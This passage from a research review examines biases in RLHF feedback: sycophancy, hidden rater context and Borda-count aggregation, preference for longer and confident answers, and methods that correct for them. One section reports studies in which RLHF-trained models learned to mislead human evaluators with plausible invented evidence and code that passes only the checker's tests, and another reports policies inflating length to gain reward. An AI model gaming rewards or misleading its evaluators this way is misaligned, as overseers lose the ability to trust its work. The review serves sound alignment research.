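Even unbiased raters can teach a reward model to favour agreement. Suppose users are right in 80% of prompts and raters always choose the accurate answer. The agreeing answer then wins 80% of comparisons. A reward model that can't tell which claims are true will fit these choices best by giving agreement a bonus of 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. The policy then receives the same bonus for agreeing with false claims. This is another case of confounding, because the truth of the user's claim affects both how often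 the better answer agrees and which answer wins. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the mix of valid and invalid claims before training and rebalancing it.

AI raters can acquire a preference for agreement from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony included avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small language model on grades based on the criteria. The trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average when the criteria emphasised a value, compared with 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The rate was higher with the emphasised value for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to reward agreement. When they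 tested 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

Researchers have not yet settled how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from raters. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, while every version with later training did. In that later training, models learn from example answers as well as from preferences, so the timing alone doesn't show that raters are responsible. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that the research does not test whether people perceive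 the answers as sycophantic.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Raters can also disagree because they want different things, and a reward model whose input doesn't identify them has to combine their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This can include the rater's identity, the instructions they followed, or a passing error of judgment.

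Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone chooses the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. But the average value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 for A and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 for B. The majority only slightly prefers A and the minority strongly prefers B, but each rater's choice counts equally.

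Better analysis of the comparisons would not solve this problem. If the majority valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.9, every choice would be the same, but B's average value would be 0.46 and A would rank above B by average value too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that comparisons with hidden context do not contain enough information to rank answers by their average value. Ratings do, provided that raters use the scale in the same way. Comparisons are also sufficient if hidden context adds the same kind of random error, independently, to the value of every answer, and that error meets mild conditions. The reward model then ranks answers correctly by average value.

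Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they outrank. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

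Adding a third answer, C, which every rater values at 0.5, reverses the reward model's ranking of A and B, even though no rater's opinion of either has changed. The majority now ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C always, which averages 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that B would beat A in about 58% of comparisons, although the raters choose B over A only 40% of the time.

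The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the majority pretended to like B least, B would beat C in only 40% of comparisons and its average would fall to 40%. A would still average 60% and would win. Raters would have to know a lot about each other to plan this, but experiments cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that people adjust their judgments when they think about what a system will learn.

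### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to make the disagreement visible. Instead of one number, their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible values with a probability for each. In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

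where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version divides the scale into fixed values and predicts a probability for each. An answer that wins some comparisons easily and loses others badly ends up with a large σ, and more data doesn't make that spread go away, because it reflects hidden context instead of a shortage of labels.

To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves account for. They tried this on HH-RLHF, in which raters chose the more helpful answer for half the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. The model was given no labels for these two sets of instructions, which made them a hidden context. With the simpler version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness ones, but only 0.53 for the two together.

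The researchers tested the effect of mixing the instructions by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 3.7% of cases when trained only on harmlessness comparisons, 52.4% when trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and 25.1% when trained on both. Harmful answers often look helpful, and the pooled score lets helpfulness make up for harm.

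They then gave each answer a score near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises answers that raters would judge very differently under the two sets of instructions.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of comparison | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
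| Fixed values, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came from the cautious score, because the same model did worse than the ordinary one when it used its average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these scores, so the experiment shows a better reward model but does not test its effect on a chatbot's behaviour.

The method can show that something is missing, but not what. A wide range might come from two sets of instructions, a clash of values or raters who found the question confusing, and someone still has to read the answers to find out which. In the two-answer example, the method would still rank A above B. The 60% win rate could come from means that are close together with little spread or far apart with a lot of spread, and A has the higher mean in both cases.

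### Bias, or a choice of voting rule

No rater in that example made a mistake, since each truthfully picked the answer they preferred of the two. The reward model got it right if the standard is the majority's choice, but wrong if the standard is average value. It seems misleading to call this a bias in the feedback, because the disagreement is about how to combine people's preferences, and better raters would not settle it.

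Both standards have advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. A chatbot trained on comparisons would learn to leave this information out, which would save most users a little time but may leave some poorer pupils unable to afford college. Averaging values would keep the information in. But averaging also gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous, and it assumes that a value of 1 means the same for everyone.

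Other kinds of hidden context are biases. A rater who prefers a false answer because they couldn't look up the facts would change their mind if they could, so it would be odd to treat their choice as a preference for false answers. Pooling their ratings with those of better-informed raters lets the error affect the reward.

The developer of the college chatbot may not have to choose between the two standards. Family income is a legitimate reason to want a different answer, so the chatbot can ask about it. Once the pupil's reply is in the prompt, the reward model can learn to score information about the grant highly for pupils who need it and lower for the rest.

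## Preference for longer answers

Raters can see how long an answer is even when they can't check its facts. Length is the easiest part of complexity bias to measure, because a program can count words. Researchers have measured length's effect on people's choices, reward models and trained policies. If the labels slightly favor longer answers, the trained policy's answers can become twice as long.

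### How much people prefer longer answers

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that preferred answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 common preference datasets. AI models supplied the labels in some of these datasets, so the finding doesn't reflect human preferences alone.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers in two datasets with human labels. In HH-RLHF, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or parts of words) and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of only 5%. In TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of only 8%.

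Another measure of the preference is how often raters choose the longer answer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that they did so 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to general questions. In the part of HH-RLHF that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used for testing in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, raters chose the longer answer 58% of the time. These preferences are slight, about 0.2 and 0.3 in log-odds.

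Length can account for a good part of a measured improvement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the models' summaries with those by the posts' own writers. People preferred the best model's summaries about 70% of the time, but correcting for length lowered this to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries. The researchers had already tried to limit the effect by using only posts whose human summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens.

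Better instructions may reduce the preference. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters had to treat each summary's length as its budget and say which summary used its budget better. Length had no significant effect on their judgments. The instruction may not be the only cause, because the task and the limits on length also differed from those in the Reddit study.

### From labels to longer answers

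Policies lengthen their answers by much more than one would expect from the labels. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of three datasets, then used each model to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Only the WebGPT labels came from human raters. In Stack, users' upvotes decided which technical answer was better. In RLCD, an AI model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions to be unhelpful.

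| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
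| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To measure how much of the reward gain from training was not due to length, the researchers sorted answers by length into 20-token groups and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, answers of similar length earned almost the same reward as before, and only 2% of the gain was not due to length. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more, and the share was 15%.

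The researchers also looked at why a slight preference for longer answers in the labels had such a large effect on the reward models. On most training pairs, a reward model gave the two answers nearly the same score. On the few pairs where the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when raters had preferred the shorter one. Length is easier to learn than the other reasons for a choice, which vary from one pair to the next.

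For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with

1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. This reward is highest when the answer hits the target, and it takes no account of what the answer says. Yet policies trained on it beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward.

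The judges in this experiment were AI models standing in for people, and they may favour length themselves. Length alone was also not enough to win. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the chosen answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those of the length-trained policies, but won only 48% and 52% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by adding description. The experiment shows that the learned rewards added little beyond a push for longer answers, but some of the extra text may have been useful.

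Direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, also makes answers longer. Park and colleagues used it to train a small language model on HH-RLHF and TL;DR. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and they grew longer as β, the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model, fell.

A policy π trained with direct preference optimization has an implicit reward, β × log[π(y)/π₀(y)], which measures how much more likely an answer y is under π than under the starting model π₀. Park and colleagues found little or no relation between this reward and length on answers from the original labelled data. On the policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward, so a developer who checked only the labelled data would have missed the length bias.

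These experiments used older models, but newer reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.37 between length and reward for three models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Some of these models had already been trained with methods meant to remove length bias. The correlations alone don't show how much bias remains, because the longer answers may have been better.

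### AI judges and length

Several of these experiments used AI models to judge the results, and an AI judge's preference for length can differ from a person's. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to judge pairs of conversations from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had preferred the longer conversation, but it often chose the longer one even when they had preferred the shorter. On a scale where zero means a judge agrees with people equally often in both cases, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

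This score is measured against people's choices, so it can't show whether people themselves overvalue length. An unbiased judge can also score above zero. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and that a person and an AI judge each pick the better answer 75% of the time, making their mistakes independently. The judge will agree with 66% of the person's choices of a longer answer but only 58% of their choices of a shorter one, because a larger share of the shorter choices are mistakes.

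More recent tests used pairs for which the right choice was clearer. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken answers that had been rated as equally good. Every AI judge tested favoured the longer answer. This bias hardly changed the overall ranking of the systems that gave the answers, because such pairs made up only about 20% of the data and no system benefited much more than the others.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges and found that most tended to favour longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 tended to favour shorter ones. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. When the extra length was filler, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o tended to mark the longer answer down. Replacing one AI judge with another may therefore change the size, or even the direction, of the length bias.

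### When longer answers deserve to win

Longer answers often contain more of what the reader wants, so a preference for them is not necessarily a bias. Hu and colleagues tried to separate length from content by dividing an answer's quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimated using its conditional entropy, a measure of how much of the text is neither predictable nor repeated.

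The researchers then changed GPT-4's answers to 805 instructions and had GPT-4 compare the new versions with the originals. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated version lost more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly. The new versions won 66% of the time when the researchers asked for comprehensive answers and 16% of the time when they asked for brief ones.

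People's judgments were similar to GPT-4's. Twenty-five researchers and technology professionals preferred the comprehensive answers to the originals 62% of the time and the brief ones only 11% of the time, an even lower rate for brief answers than GPT-4's.

This changes how we should read another of Hu and colleagues' results. All ten of the popular reward models they tested gave comprehensive answers the highest average score, the originals the next highest and brief answers the lowest. Their human raters ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order, so the reward models may have been largely right, although the researchers present the scores as evidence of length bias. To establish a bias, they would need to show that the gaps between the scores were larger than people's preferences justified.

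More information doesn't always make an answer better. GPT-4's original answers averaged 364 words. Versions of about 700 words beat them 71% of the time, but versions of about 900 words won only 67%. Measuring information by entropy also doesn't show whether anyone needs it. In one case, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer with hundreds of words of reasoning, while people preferred a much shorter one.

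Some tasks have no single correct length. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the right balance between brevity and coverage in a summary depends on what the reader wants it for. If the instructions don't state the purpose, two raters can prefer summaries of different lengths without either being wrong.

### Comparing answers at equal length

Researchers often want to know whether a new model would still win if its answers were no longer than its rival's. One method is to fit an equation to the judges' choices:

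log-odds(A beats B) = a + b × (length of A − length of B)

Here b is the effect of length, and a is the advantage that remains when the lengths are equal. If model A wins 70% of comparisons while writing 20 more tokens than B, and each extra token adds 0.01 to the log-odds of winning, correcting for length lowers A's log-odds from 0.85 to 0.65 and its win rate to 66%.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used this kind of correction for summaries, because those from a model trained on human feedback averaged 161 characters and those from the starting model averaged 132. It warns that the result is reliable only if the equation describes the effect of length correctly, and suggests that training all the models to write summaries of similar length would be better.

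AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with fixed reference answers, also reports a win rate that uses regression to correct for length. Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths instead. They wrote five sets of reference answers, each in a different length range, from under 200 words up to 800–1,000 words, and compared each test answer with a reference in the same range. The table gives the results for three altered versions of GPT-4's answers.

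| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, original references | AlpacaEval's corrected win rate | People, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be brief | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be comprehensive | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues criticise the corrected win rate for differing so much from people's judgments in the first column. But people were comparing answers of unequal length there, and the correction is meant to estimate the result for equal lengths. The last column is a fairer test, and the corrected rate is closer to it in all three rows. It is still far off in the third row, where it shows no advantage for the detailed answers over the originals, although people preferred the detailed answers to references of similar length 59% of the time.

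Hu and colleagues also used matched references to check how much of the benefit of direct preference optimization came from length. They tested three sizes of the open model TÜLU 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. On the original benchmark, the training raised win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points. With matched references, the gains fell to 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so length accounted for less than half of each.

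Comparing answers of equal length can't show whether the extra text in a longer answer was worth reading, because it removes the advantage of useful detail along with the advantage of padding.

### Penalising length

The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Park and colleagues worked out how to do this in direct preference optimization, where there is no separate reward to subtract from. If training is to maximise the reward minus α for each token, the formula for the raters' choices becomes

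log-odds(A beats B) = [implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B] + α × (length of A − length of B)

The length term accounts for part of each choice, and the policy learns from the rest. Park and colleagues set α to 0.01 in one of their tests on HH-RLHF. At that value, if one answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term alone predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time. If they do, their choices don't train the policy to make long answers more likely. If they choose the longer answer more often, the policy learns from the excess.

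With the length penalty, the policy's answers stayed close in length to the starting model's. GPT-4 also preferred them more often than answers of the same length from policies trained without the penalty, with win rates nearly 20% higher on HH-RLHF and 15% higher on TL;DR. However, someone has to choose α, and the method penalizes useful and useless tokens equally. A length penalty can also lead to other faults, such as the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues found.

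### Balancing pairs by length difference

Another approach is to change the data before training the reward model. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers of the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM did this. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each group so that the longer answer won as often as the shorter one.

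Suppose a bucket has 60 pairs in which the longer answer won and 40 in which the shorter one did. The developers can balance it by randomly discarding 20 of the 60. This lowers the log-odds of the longer answer winning by log(60/40), or about 0.41, for every pair in the bucket. A pair in which raters would have been evenly split now appears to favour the shorter answer by 60% to 40%. This adjustment is correct if the longer answers' overall advantage came from bias. If they won because they contained more information, balancing removes a legitimate preference.

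Hou and colleagues did not test balancing separately from the rest of their training, and most of their policies still wrote longer answers. The larger model's answers grew from an average of 306 tokens to 380 after reinforcement learning, and to 411 after direct preference optimization. The smaller model's answers became slightly shorter with reinforcement learning.

Singhal and colleagues tested balancing separately, with mixed results. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09, the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's, and AI judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the resulting policy lost to the ordinary one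 more often than it won.

A method that did not target length preserved accuracy better. It added training pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was preferred to an answer to a different question. This trained the reward models to favor relevant answers and reduced the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 without lowering accuracy. The policies trained on these reward models still had mixed results.

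### Separating length within the reward model

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) keep all the data and train two models together. The main model has 7 billion parameters. The second has 560 million and a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. The researchers also add random noise to the second model's input, which obscures the meaning of the text but not its length.

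During training, the program multiplies the two models' scores and adjusts both models so that the product predicts the raters' choices. When length alone predicts a choice, the small model can account for it, so the main model has less to learn from that pair. After training, the developers discard the small model and use the main one to train the policy.

On 4,000 answers, an ordinary reward model gave higher scores to longer answers, while the main model's scores varied less with length. But the small model isn't trained to detect length specifically, so it may also pick up other simple patterns, including some that raters are right to care about.

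ODIN, a related method, gives a single reward model one output for length and another for quality, and developers then use only the quality output. It assumes that reward rises linearly with length.

### Fitting a curve to the length effect

Zhao and colleagues doubted the straight line, so their method learns the shape of the effect from the data. It has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model and let it acquire whatever length bias the labels contain.
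2. They train a small network to predict the reward model's scores from the number of tokens alone. The network can't see the text, so it can learn only the part of the score that follows length.
3. They train the reward model again to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, eight steps at a time, so that the small network can follow the bias as it changes.

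The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token can't match this shape. If the bonus grows by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and then stops growing, a 500-token answer gets a bonus of 1, but a penalty of 0.01 per token would subtract 5.

Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models on HH-RLHF. They measured how often each one's choices matched people's, then used each to label data for direct preference optimization. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. GPT-4 judged the trained policies against the starting model, with a correction for length.

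| Reward model | Agreement when people chose the longer answer | Agreement when people chose the shorter answer | Agreement on all pairs | Policy's corrected win rate | Policy's average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 62.2% | 174 |

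The fitted curve gave the most even agreement, the shortest answers and the highest win rate. Overall agreement hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that would have missed the difference between the reward models. The ordinary reward model based on another language model, Gemma2-9B, did even worse when people had chosen the shorter answer, agreeing with them 48% of the time. The fitted curve raised this to 66%.

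A correction for length bias may not work on new data. When *One Bias After Another* tested one on answers unlike those used to develop it, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44 in one model and didn't change significantly in two others. Long answers also often have more formatting, so *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length.

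### Prompts that call for detail

All of these corrections assume that length should either have no effect on the reward or have the same effect for every prompt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong. People often prefer thorough explanations, and sometimes they ask for a long answer.

A reward model that ignores length cannot identify a two-line reply to a request for a detailed travel plan as poor unless it has learned to detect missing content.

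Zhao and colleagues describe a more flexible method by Bu and colleagues (2025), which analyses the prompt and then adjusts the reward to suit it. A request for a definition can therefore get a different correction from a request for an essay. This works best when the prompt makes clear how much detail the user wants. A user who asks only how vaccines work might want a paragraph or a page.

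## Preference for confident and expert-sounding answers

Raters notice an answer's length, tone, vocabulary and formatting before they check any of its claims, but they have to search to find an error such as a false date in the third paragraph. Metz and colleagues group the preferences for longer answers and for expert-sounding ones under complexity bias.

### Why style stands in for quality

Judging answers by tone can be sensible when they are hard to check. Suppose that 80% of confident answers are correct, compared with 60% of hesitant ones, and that mistakes are independent. If a rater compares one of each and only one is correct, a rater who always picks the confident answer will be right 73% of the time without looking anything up.

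Training on raters' preference for confident answers makes tone a less reliable guide to accuracy, because the policy can increase its reward by sounding more confident, which is easier than getting more facts right. Once every answer sounds confident, raters can't use tone to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what raters notice in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models. One group of crd raters scored 900 texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, and another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Raters agreed least about factual errors, which take the most work to find.

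Raters' general impression of an answer also affected whether they marked errors in it. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, even though they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request.

### Assertiveness and complexity

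In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions. These asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, a cautious and uncertain one, one with long words and technical terms, or one in language suited to a child. The models wrote 1,500 answers, including some with no instruction about style. Crowd raters marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers with each kind of error, excluding refusals.

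| Style requested | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Misstates the request, crowd | Misstates the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the crowd raters marked them less often in the assertive answers. The crowd raters' rate was 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers and only 9% for assertive ones. Misstatements of the request followed the same pattern.

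The researchers' own rates are less certain than the drop in the crowd's marks, because the researchers checked about a fifth as many answers and knew what they were testing. If they divided their sample evenly, they checked about 60 answers in each style, which gives each rate a standard error of about five percentage points.

Complex language did not hide factual errors from the crowd. The crowd marked about as many in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found somewhat fewer in complex answers, so the gap between the two groups was 14.3 points for complex answers and 19.9 for simple ones. Hosking and colleagues report that complexity did hide repetition. They found it in 15.2% of complex answers and 1.7% of simple ones, while the crowd marked it in 3.2% and 0.3%. But the crowd's rate was about a fifth of the researchers' rate in both cases, and the researchers' 1.7%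 was one answer out of 60.

Overall quality scores correlated positively with how assertive an answer seemed (0.68) and how complex it seemed (0.53). These correlations don't show that style caused the higher scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. Raters tended to see simply worded answers as less assertive, so some of the apparent preference for complexity may be a preference for assertiveness.

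### Confidence in trained models

Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. They compared Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF, to Cohere's Command 52B, fine-tuned on preference scores. Among answers of similar rated quality, raters found Llama 2's more assertive. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in size and training data. The comparison does suggest that a model can get high ratings with less assertive answers.

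*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examines preference datasets used in RLHF and finds that people were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* finds that every reward model it tested preferred wrong answers stated plainly to wrong answers that expressed doubt. This preference is hard to defend, because a reader is better off with a warning if the answer is wrong. When the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

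### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model against a fallible reward makes its mistakes harder for people to spot. They used two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, people earned more for correct judgments.

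The researchers trained two policies on the reading task, one with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model based on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs, which was by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one.

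| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken judgments, before and after training | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' real accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't explain the increase there. People didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those written before training.

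The trained models' mistakes were harder to see. Before training, arguments were sometimes self-contradictory or used invented evidence that was nonsensical or irrelevant. Training made them more consistent and their invented quotations and statistics more plausible. The faulty programs became more tangled, so people relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. In one case, a trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

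Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, giving credit only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. With this reward, accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, made the errors more convincing.

### Problems with the reading experiment

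*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that the reading experiment was less realistic than it seemed. The training program cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they had no way to identify the right answer, and the policy usually had no way to work it out. Making the argument more persuasive was therefore nearly all the policy could learn.

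Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the other changes also mattered.

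The researchers did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two policies. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem, because the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters often can't check everything either. Wen and colleagues' original paper does not mention this. Their human results still show that a policy trained on a reward that can't detect errors can become better at fooling people. The results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, where developers try to give the policy and the reward model the information they need. But developers come close to the conditions of the original experiment when they ask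 raters to judge claims the raters have no time to check.

### What people say they value and what they reward

If raters reward style by mistake, their ratings may not match what they say they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important seven qualities of an AI answer were to them, including factuality, helpfulness and safety. They then talked to chatbots, with up to four models answering each opening prompt, and rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

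The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and measured 12 features of the text. Ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length, and 1.93 points higher for the same increase in lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points. None of these features were among the seven qualities in the survey. Cautionary phrases, which the researchers used as a measure of safety, made almost no difference to ratings.

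The researchers then asked whether people who said they cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. The answer depended on how they measured the quality:

| Measure of the quality | Extra reward from people who gave it higher priority |
|---|---|
| One feature of the text, chosen to match the quality | 0.00 points |
| All 12 features, weighted by how well they predicted people's impressions | 0.33 points |
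| Other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 points |

Each figure is the average, over the seven qualities, of how many more rating points people gave to an answer one standard deviation higher on the measure if they had ranked the quality one standard deviation higher among their priorities. The difference between the first and last rows held up in repeated tests, but the middle row was not clearly different from either.

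The first measure was often poor. For factuality, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relation to how factual people found an answer. People did find longer answers more factual. In the last row, people who gave factuality a high priority tended to reward models that others found factual. The average effect nearly disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with impressions of a different quality, so the result was not just a general liking for good models.

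Nobody checked whether the answers were true, so the study can't show how often people mistook style for accuracy. People may sincerely value accuracy and still reward a long answer because it looks accurate. Chen and colleagues also found that people's impressions of the 21 models on different qualities were highly correlated, so it is harder to tell which quality people were responding to.

People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length.

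### One bias or several?

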